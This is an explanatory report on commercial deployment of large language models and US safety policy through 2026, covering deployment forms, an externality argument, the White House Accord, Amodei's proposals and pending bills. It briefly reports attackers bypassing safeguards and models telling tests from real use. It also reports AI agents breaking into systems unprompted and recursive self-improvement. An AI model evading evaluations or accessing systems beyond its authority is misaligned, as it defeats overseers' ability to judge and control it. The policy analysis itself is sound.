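# Commercial deployment of large language models: safety, national security and public policy

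## How a commercial product became a concern of governments

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text and other data to produce text, code and actions on request. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to LLMs to the public, businesses and governments. A model that can find a flaw in a program for an owner who wants to repair it can also find that flaw for a thief. Since about 2023, governments have treated the safety of these products as a matter of security as well as consumer protection. Governments disagree with one another about what to do, and so do the companies.

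In the first stage of training, a model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its network. This process repeats over an enormous body of text. Developers then refine the model through post-training, which gets it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The finished model is a file of numbers, and because no programmer specifies what it will be able to do, the developer has to find out by trying it.

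Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. Few companies have one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some writers include danger in the definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that "could" have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. It uses "could" because many of the precautions it proposes, such as testing, come before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. It also acknowledges that its definition is too loose to put into a regulation.

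### Forms of deployment

Deploying a model means putting it to use, whether by selling it to the public, releasing it to selected users or using it inside the developer's own company. The developer's control over a deployed model depends mostly on whose computers hold the weights.

| Form | What the developer can observe | What it can limit | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Conversations and account details | Topics, volume of use, accounts | The model, for everyone at once |
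| Programming interface | Requests from a customer's software, often without the person behind them | Volume, permitted uses, customers | One customer's access, or the model |
| Agent | The steps that pass through the developer's systems | Tools, permissions, spending | Future actions, but none already taken |
| Restricted release | Use by organisations it has vetted | Who gets in, and for what work | Access, partner by partner |
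| Open weights | Almost nothing | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce | Nothing |
| Internal use | Everything, if it keeps records | Staff access and permissions | The model, without any customer noticing |

A programming interface lets another company's software send requests to the model, so the model's developer may see a question about a chemical without knowing whether it came from a student or someone planning a poisoning.

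An agent carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, are a consumer example. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), each dot has its own remote computer, can sign in to websites with the user's permission, and can make purchases that the user confirms. OpenAI can switch a dot off but cannot recall emails the dot has already sent.

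Under restricted release, a developer gives only vetted users access to a model or its most dangerous functions. This became common practice among frontier developers in April 2026. That month, according to the trade magazine R&D World (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI began to require users to apply for access to models for security work, and OpenAI did the same with a model for the life sciences.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of this control. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer cannot recall the model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it without being monitored. A developer can also lose control unintentionally. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and Anderljung and colleagues record that users had posted the weights on several public websites within a week.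 A developer can also lose control if someone steals the weights before the model has any customers, which is one reason governments are also concerned about models that companies use only internally.

Safeguards are not reliable even when a developer keeps a model's weights private. These are measures meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests, such as refusal training, filters and account checks. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

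### What makes the product a security matter

Many ordinary goods, such as fertiliser, are dual use, meaning they serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. With LLMs the two purposes are unusually hard to separate, because the harm may depend entirely on context that the developer cannot see. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of copywriting, which is helpful in a company newsletter and harmful in a propaganda campaign, and observe that nearly every attempt to block bad uses also blocks some good ones.

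Unlike a fertiliser maker, which has to produce and ship every tonne, an LLM developer trains one model and serves every buyer with it. Each request costs very little compared with training. According to R&D World, a million tokens of output, several novels' worth of text, cost $30 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mid-2026 and 87 cents from V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Far more people can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one. A trick that defeats the safeguards for one user also tends to work for others until the developer fixes the flaw.

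Developers also learn late what their models can do. Anderljung and colleagues describe abilities, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, that improved abruptly as models grew, even though the models' overall error rate fell smoothly. They acknowledge that other researchers doubt these jumps are real. Whether or not they are, nobody can test for everything a general-purpose model might do, and users keep finding new abilities after release. Users discovered, for instance, that telling a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems. Testing has since become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so an evaluation could miss a dangerous ability.

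Finally, governments depend on private firms for information about frontier models. States ran the nuclear programmes of the twentieth century and knew what their own laboratories had built, but companies build frontier models and have commercial reasons to withhold important information. Simon Mattias Koser, a founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World that governments could monitor data centres much as they monitor uranium enrichment, since the largest draw a gigawatt or more. This would show who is training a large model, but to learn whether the finished model can break into a bank's computer systems, a government needs either information from the developer or access to the model.

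### The externality argument

The economic case for government action on LLMs is based on externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction.

Suppose a release would earn a firm 100. The firm expects to pay 5 in compensation for harm, while the expected loss to third parties is 200. The firm expects to gain 95, so it goes ahead with the release, even if nobody there is reckless. For everyone together, the expected result is 100 minus 200, a loss of 100. The compensation doesn't change this total because it only moves money from the firm to the injured.

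The effect of a remedy depends on how the losses are distributed. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and causes damage of 2,000, while the other nine cause none, so the expected loss is again 200. Suppose also that a test costs 5 and that the firm withholds any model that fails it. A restricted release earns only 40 but cuts the expected loss to 10.

| Invented case | Firm's expected result | Expected loss to third parties | Total for everyone |
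|---|---|---|---|
| General release, firm pays 5 | 95 | 200 | −100 |
| General release, firm pays for all harm | −100 | 200 | −100 |
| Test that catches 8 dangerous models in 10 | 86 | 40 | 47 |
| Test that catches 5 dangerous models in 10 | 87.5 | 100 | −10 |
| Restricted release | about 40 | 10 | 30 |

Liability changes the firm's incentives. An untested general release stops being profitable once the firm expects to pay more than 100 in damages, which is half the expected harm. Under full liability, the firm's result equals the total for everyone, so it would run the better test and expect 47. If only the weaker test existed, it would choose the restricted release and expect 30. But a firm cannot pay more than it has. If its assets are 100, the worst outcome costs it 100, and a one in ten chance of that outcome makes the expected loss 10. An untested general release then leaves it with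 90, compared with 85 if it runs the better test, so it releases without testing. Injured people must also trace the damage to the model. Liability therefore works well for harms that are frequent, traceable and moderate in size, but does much less about rare disasters.

Testing can show a firm that its model is dangerous without changing its incentive to release it. With compensation at its original level, a firm that knows its model is dangerous expects to pay 50 and still earns 100. Testing therefore has to be combined with a rule, sufficient liability or the firm's own conscience. The test also has to be accurate. The same policy produces a gain of 47 when the test catches four-fifths of dangerous models, but a loss of 10 when it catches half.

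Restricted release changes who can do harm. In this example, it leaves society as a whole better off than a general release would, but the firm gives up more than half of its profit.

Opponents of regulation point to weaknesses in this argument. Buyers often gain more from a product than they pay. If that surplus were 150, the general release would have a net benefit of 50, yet a firm under full liability that could neither test the model nor restrict it would hold it back. A rival may also be about to release something equivalent, in which case holding back prevents only part of the 200. Anderljung and colleagues found in 2023 that other developers commonly matched new results within one to two years, and by late 2025 Bengio estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Firms also fear damage to their reputation, not just financial loss. Cyprus Mail's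 *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic listed misuse and security threats among the risks in its 2026 prospectus. The most serious problem is that nobody knows the real figures. If the expected loss were 10 instead of 200, the plain commercial release would yield a total of 90, and even the better test would lower that to 85.

### Scale of use and revenue

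Commercial use of large language models has grown very fast. Most of the public figures come from the companies, and few outsiders can check them. A report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), gives OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT's weekly users as 100 million in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026. In December 2026 OpenAI said it had more than 100 million paying customers, counting both consumer subscriptions and business seats. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), though a monthly count is always higher than a weekly one. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November.

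Anthropic's revenue figures are more reliable than most because they appear in a filing with the US securities regulator. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. The better-known figure of $81 billion is a run rate for the end of October. Anthropic calculates it by multiplying usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times monthly subscription fees, so one strong month inflates the result. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives about $68 billion.

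OpenAI is still private. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, puts its revenue at $10 billion a quarter, according to Mediasat. OpenAI told investors that its revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of September, while another report put the figure at $70 billion. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* does not resolve the discrepancy. OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently, so the size of Anthropic's apparent lead is uncertain.

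Both spend heavily to earn this income. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing. Commitments this large make each month of delay in selling a finished model very expensive.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the caution a publicity stunt. Governments had almost no part in the episode.

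ChatGPT drew governments' attention to large language models. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 and reported a million users five days later. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no laboratory paused its training.

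The US government began with voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights. On 30 October President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers to tell the government about any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and share the results of their safety tests. Anderljung and colleagues had cited the same figure that summer as a possible way to identify models beyond any yet trained. The order did not require anyone to get permission to release a model.

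In November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, the European Union and more than two dozen other governments signed a declaration that named misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity as risks of the most advanced AI. Governments at the summit also commissioned the scientific assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*, and the United Kingdom and the United States each set up a public body to test models. At the follow-up meeting in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a company must take when its models reach certain levels of capability.

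President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement. The companies' promises remained, but no federal rule backed them.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit serious software flaws, only to approved partners. As with GPT-2 seven years earlier, the developer alone decided how widely to release its model. This time the US government responded within two months. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers to voluntarily show the government such models early.

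### Four views

Some argue that companies should deploy quickly under voluntary commitments, because the benefits are large and rivals will not wait. Current US policy is close to this view. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and in September 2026 he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Others want binding law on frontier developers, with audits and mandatory incident reports, and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently ban AI that exceeds human intelligence. A third group wants the government to control access to the strongest models, as it does with other strategic technology. Sceptics reply that the danger is overstated, or that it comes from a few companies or states having sole access to such models.

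Much of this dispute is about quantities that the externality argument leaves unspecified. The size of the expected loss depends on how much models add to the tools that hackers, weapon makers and propagandists already have, and on whether developers can control their own agents. Mandatory testing is worthwhile only if a government can judge a model before its release. Restricting access achieves little if an equivalent model soon becomes available from abroad. Voluntary commitments hold only if a firm will accept the payoff of 40 while a competitor pursues the 95. When the military is the buyer, the state that would write the rules is also the customer, and it may want fewer restrictions than the seller does.

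## The case for fast deployment under voluntary commitments

The Trump administration and much of the US technology industry want companies to release new models quickly and manage their safety themselves. Most people who hold this view accept that a model can be dangerous, but they think delay is dangerous too, because customers go without a useful tool while a rival, possibly a Chinese one, catches up. They also expect a developer to find and fix a fault in its own model sooner than a regulator could. In the externality argument's terms, they put the expected loss from a typical release far below 200 and the benefit to buyers well above the price.

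### A lead over China

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has led the administration's work on AI since October 2026. He argues that falling behind would increase the risks from America's adversaries. "Being first will better enable us to address those risks," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. If American firms have the best model for finding software flaws, for example, American banks and utilities can repair their systems before a Chinese model finds the same flaws.

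The administration also sees a lead in AI as a source of influence abroad. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to promote exports of complete American systems, from chips to applications, so that other countries would not come to depend on Chinese ones. The *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* describes AI as a foundation of economic growth, national security and global competitiveness.

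Clayton therefore opposes a slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown to give evaluators more time with new models. Clayton answered, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy" (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*).

How much a safety review would shorten a developer's lead depends on what the developer may do while it waits. Suppose an American company is eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, finishes a model every three months, and has to wait a month for each review. If it can train the next model in the meantime, every release comes a month late and its lead in released models shrinks once, to seven months. If it has to stop work during each review, each model takes four months. It then loses three months of its lead each year and has none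 left in less than three years. Clayton's argument is much stronger against reviews that stop work than against reviews that only delay release.

Being first may protect a country from an adversary's models, but it does nothing about faults in the country's own models, and a company hurrying to stay ahead has less time to find those faults.

### The AI Action Plan and the case against early rules

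The White House set out its approach in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the 28-page plan contains more than 90 policy actions, and its main drafter was Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a guide for businesses by the law firm Skadden, lists the plan's tools as deregulation, permitting, procurement and export control. Agencies are to remove rules that hold AI back, approve data centres faster, buy AI for their own use, and sell American systems to allies while keeping key technology from adversaries.

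The plan treats slow adoption as a problem in its own right. Its supporters expect wide use to spread the economic benefits and strengthen defenders. A hospital with two IT staff cannot afford a security team, but it can pay for a model that checks its software. If only a few approved companies can get that model, the hospital has to wait while criminals look for a substitute. The plan encourages open weights for similar reasons, since they let start-ups and researchers work independently of a large supplier. This case depends on the hospital repairing its systems before an attacker uses a similar model to break in.

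Supporters also argue, with good examples, that rules written now will fit the next models badly. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it sorted systems mainly by intended use. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had no single intended use, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill they were already negotiating. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model, though the model it was built on took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Advocates of regulation reply that a law can impose a duty to test and leave the numbers to an agency, which can revise them. Opponents expect such an agency to add requirements more readily than it drops them.

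Supporters of voluntary commitments also expect large companies to learn how to influence a licensing system. A licence has a fixed cost, which a big firm spreads over more revenue. If getting one cost $20 million, Anthropic would spend about 0.1 per cent of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, while a start-up might spend its whole annual budget. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about regulation that would favour it, which the company denied. The argument about fixed costs is weak for frontier models, because developing one already costs hundreds of millions of dollars and a licence would add little. The cost would matter far more if the rules also covered smaller developers and businesses that adapt other companies' models.

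### The order against state AI laws

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so states have written their own. The administration argues that fifty sets of rules would slow a national industry and be hardest on start-ups with few lawyers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to achieve an effect similar to the moratorium's by executive order.

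The executive order President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with laws on that list risked losing some federal broadband money. The order did not strike down any state law, which a president cannot do alone. It criticised a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, claiming that it might force models to give false answers. It also asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions including those on child safety and on states' own use of AI.

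That proposal followed in the *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), which would preempt state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's machine-generated summary. The proposal's prospects worsened that November, when Democrats won control of the next Congress.

Complying with fifty state regimes is probably less expensive than it sounds, because a company can often follow the strictest law everywhere. Supporters of preemption dislike that outcome too, since it lets one large state such as California make policy for the country. Critics of preemption are more concerned about what would replace the state laws. If Congress removed them without creating federal duties, the main constraints left on developers would be general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, and their own promises.

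### The White House Accord

The administration's preferred alternative to new regulation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not the usual sense of AI that far exceeds human ability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of the same day that replaces "artificial intelligence" with the new term in federal use.

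The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amodei had called for a slowdown that same month, so signing did not imply support for the administration's whole position.

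The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments, which the Accord calls layers of controls and audits. The first refers to "alignment", meaning how closely a model's behavior matches what its developer intends.

| Layer | What each company promises | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which test results call for action |
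| Internal team | Give a team the power to check that controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
| External assessment | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator who checks the same things | The choice of auditor, the methods, and whether to publish the findings |
| Board committee | Appoint an independent committee of directors to oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | How quickly to fix them |

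The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. The Accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The external audit is the most substantial of the commitments, because developers still do much of their own safety testing, but its scope is limited. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and the text sets no single method of testing. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a weak control that works as designed could pass. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to tell the government or the public what the audit found.

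The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the worry about incumbents. The firms that will agree on the first standards are among the largest in the industry, and the start-ups that the administration wants to protect did not sign.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Clayton that coordinates federal work on AI. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, as Riley reports, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice advise from outside. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said it would consult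 consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The Force's charter gives it two aims that may conflict. It must plan for AI-enabled threats to society "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition". Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that a report on risks and opportunities was due within 120 days, which would be about 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The report will also examine how the government handles disclosures of hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements that agencies can make under their existing powers. According to Hindustan Times, officials told the Journal that industry would remain the primary manager of risk, and that the Force's work could continue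 past the deadline or move to an agency.

Attorney General Todd Blanche created the Justice Department's own task force by a memorandum of 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes its six functions. The task force organises criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, keeps investigations from interfering with each other, recommends priorities and acts as the department's link to Clayton's group. It also handles the department's own civil lawsuits over AI, and it writes guidance for prosecutors and advises on legislation. Its members include the FBI and the National Security Division. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, it took over the cases and staff of the department's earlier AI task force, which was set up to challenge state laws.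 The new task force therefore coordinates both the prosecution of people who misuse AI and the lawsuits against states that regulate it.

### Self-policing without penalties

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and other critics object that this approach leaves companies to police themselves and does not punish those that fail. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so a company that skips its audit breaks no law.

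Defenders of the approach reply that companies have their own reasons to keep their commitments. Businesses will not buy a model they distrust, and an embarrassing failure would strengthen the case for the regulation that the industry wants to avoid. Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

They can also point to laws that already apply. When federal prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, they consider how well it tried to prevent wrongdoing. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge such efforts at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A developer that had ignored its own auditors might face harsher treatment as a result. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company could also be penalized for making a public safety promise it never meant to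 keep. However, the Accord's wording may be too general to support such a case.

Existing law answers part of the objection. It can punish a company that lies or commits a crime, but careless testing often involves neither. The main federal hacking statute applies to people who access a computer intentionally, so it fits poorly when an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed such break-ins. Prosecution also comes after the harm, and the largest possible losses exceed what any company could pay.

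### What accepting a review concedes

The administration has never relied on company judgement alone. The Action Plan recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian model-testing body, work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up voluntary government review of models with strong cyber capabilities before their release.

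Voluntary government review makes sense only if the government might notice something the developer missed or give more weight to dangers to outsiders. Advocates of binding law make the same two assumptions. Supporters of voluntary review can still argue that it should be quick and cover few models, and that companies should stay free to refuse. Sacks reportedly warned Trump in May that voluntary review could become a requirement. That could happen without a new law, because once most large developers submit their models, customers and insurers may avoid a company that does not.

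If a model does badly in the review and the developer releases it anyway, officials will know about the danger but will have no power under the voluntary scheme to stop the release. If they do have that power, the review is no longer voluntary for the models that matter most.

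## The case for binding law on frontier developers

Supporters of binding law want officials to be able to stop a dangerous release. They argue first that the harm a model does to outsiders is an externality, so its developer bears little of it. Competition makes this worse, because one company that refuses to hold back can undo the restraint of the others.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models. With the invented figures from the externality argument, a general release earns a company 100 and a restricted release earns it 40. Attackers need only one unrestricted model to cause the expected loss of 200. If both companies release generally, they earn 200 between them, and the total for everyone after the loss is zero. If only one restricts its model, it gives up 60 in income, but attackers use the other model, so the loss stays at 200 and the total falls to −60. If a law makes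 both restrict their models, they earn 80 between them, the loss is at most 20, and the total is at least 60.

In the autumn of 2026, one company held back alone. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google's models may have been safe, but Anthropic's delay did not slow their release.

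### Who wants binding law

Supporters of binding law disagree about how much it should forbid. Dario Amodei wants Congress to regulate companies like his own without stopping them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to outlaw AI that surpasses human intelligence. CityNews reports that Irreplaceable, a group that models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants to halt all frontier development while Congress writes a good law. In a September poll by AP-NORC, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though the result does not show which of these laws they would support.

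Some Republicans want binding rules too. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia wrote a bill that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by more than two to one.

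### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for federal legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and a pace of development tied to safety. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks developers can build AI safely and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

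Under his plan, companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Independent testers would then examine the model, and the government could block any model it judged unsafe.

Embedded evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as an employee. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, they would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and whether those practices work as described. The White House Accord does not ask its auditors to judge adequacy.

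The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Developers already do this in part, and Amodei wants the law to prevent the full form, in which a model would build its successor with no human involvement. Developers could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones for its first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to test the model and improve its protections. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

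The rule would limit how often models can improve on one another, but not how large each improvement is. If a model could build a better successor in a week, a developer with no limit could go through 52 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would make each cycle 67 days long and allow about five generations, while a 90-day wait would allow just under four. New models currently take months to build, and older models can do the work during the wait, so for now the rule would slow a developer only slightly. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects that progress could still accelerate dramatically from today's pace, which would be true if each of those four or five generations were a large step.

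Amodei's last principle would require companies to meet safety thresholds before they make their models more capable. The requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a power to block models puts it on the government. It depends on someone defining a threshold that a developer can meet and an outsider can check.

Critics doubt that Anthropic will lobby for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but points out that Anthropic has so far supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei has promised to make the five principles one of his top priorities, with states largely free to go further. An earlier Anthropic proposal was also stricter than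 the October draft. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it included a power to block risky models and would have let Congress override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

### OpenAI and the coalition letter

OpenAI's position has changed more than once. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In March 2025 the company asked the Trump administration to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal officials. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Common Dreams judges Amodei's plan to be more detailed than the proposals of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and more explicit about what companies may not do.

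On 16 September 2026 twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for stronger rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published the letter (ARI, 2026), and those who signed it include Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories ask for mandatory standards that the government sets and enforces, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to add requirements. They also want outsiders to examine models before companies use them internally.

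The letter differs most from the White House Accord on who writes the standards. Under the Accord, companies meet to agree on them. The letter's signatories think companies have lost the right to set them, because they have released products that endangered users and have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Amodei signed the Accord, but his own plan is closer to the letter because he would accept a government power to block models.

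### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have introduced several bills on frontier safety, but neither chamber has passed one.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main effect | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Requires safety frameworks, audits and incident reports; lets the Commerce Department suspend a model | In House committees; Trahan is revising it |
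| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Requires developers to be able to shut models down; lets Homeland Security order it | In a House committee |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Makes federal testing a condition of release | In a Senate committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development | Introduced in September |
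| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | Obernolte, Lieu | Combines more than 20 earlier proposals, including support for whistleblowers | No committee vote |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460) | Obernolte, with Lieu as a co-sponsor | Protects employees who report dangers | No committee vote |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

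The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. All would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The strictest tier, which begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also require developers to hire a government-licensed verifier to keep judging whether their precautions are good enough.

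The bill defines "good enough" in nearly the same way as the externality argument does. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A verifier would therefore have to estimate probabilities and sizes that nobody knows.

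The bill lets officials raise the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation compute threshold but not lower it, so a developer that approached the frontier with as little compute as DeepSeek used would not be covered until Congress amended the law.

If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, sale or internal use. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause that creates this power also bars federal officials from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way.

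The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of September 2025 would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme would also prepare options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

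The Sanders-Casar ban would be hard to apply. Models already outperform most people at many tasks, so a court would need a test for when a model has surpassed people in general, and a developer might not know whether its model had done so until it had finished training. The bill also pauses advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation, which would give legislators time to write such a test.

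### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

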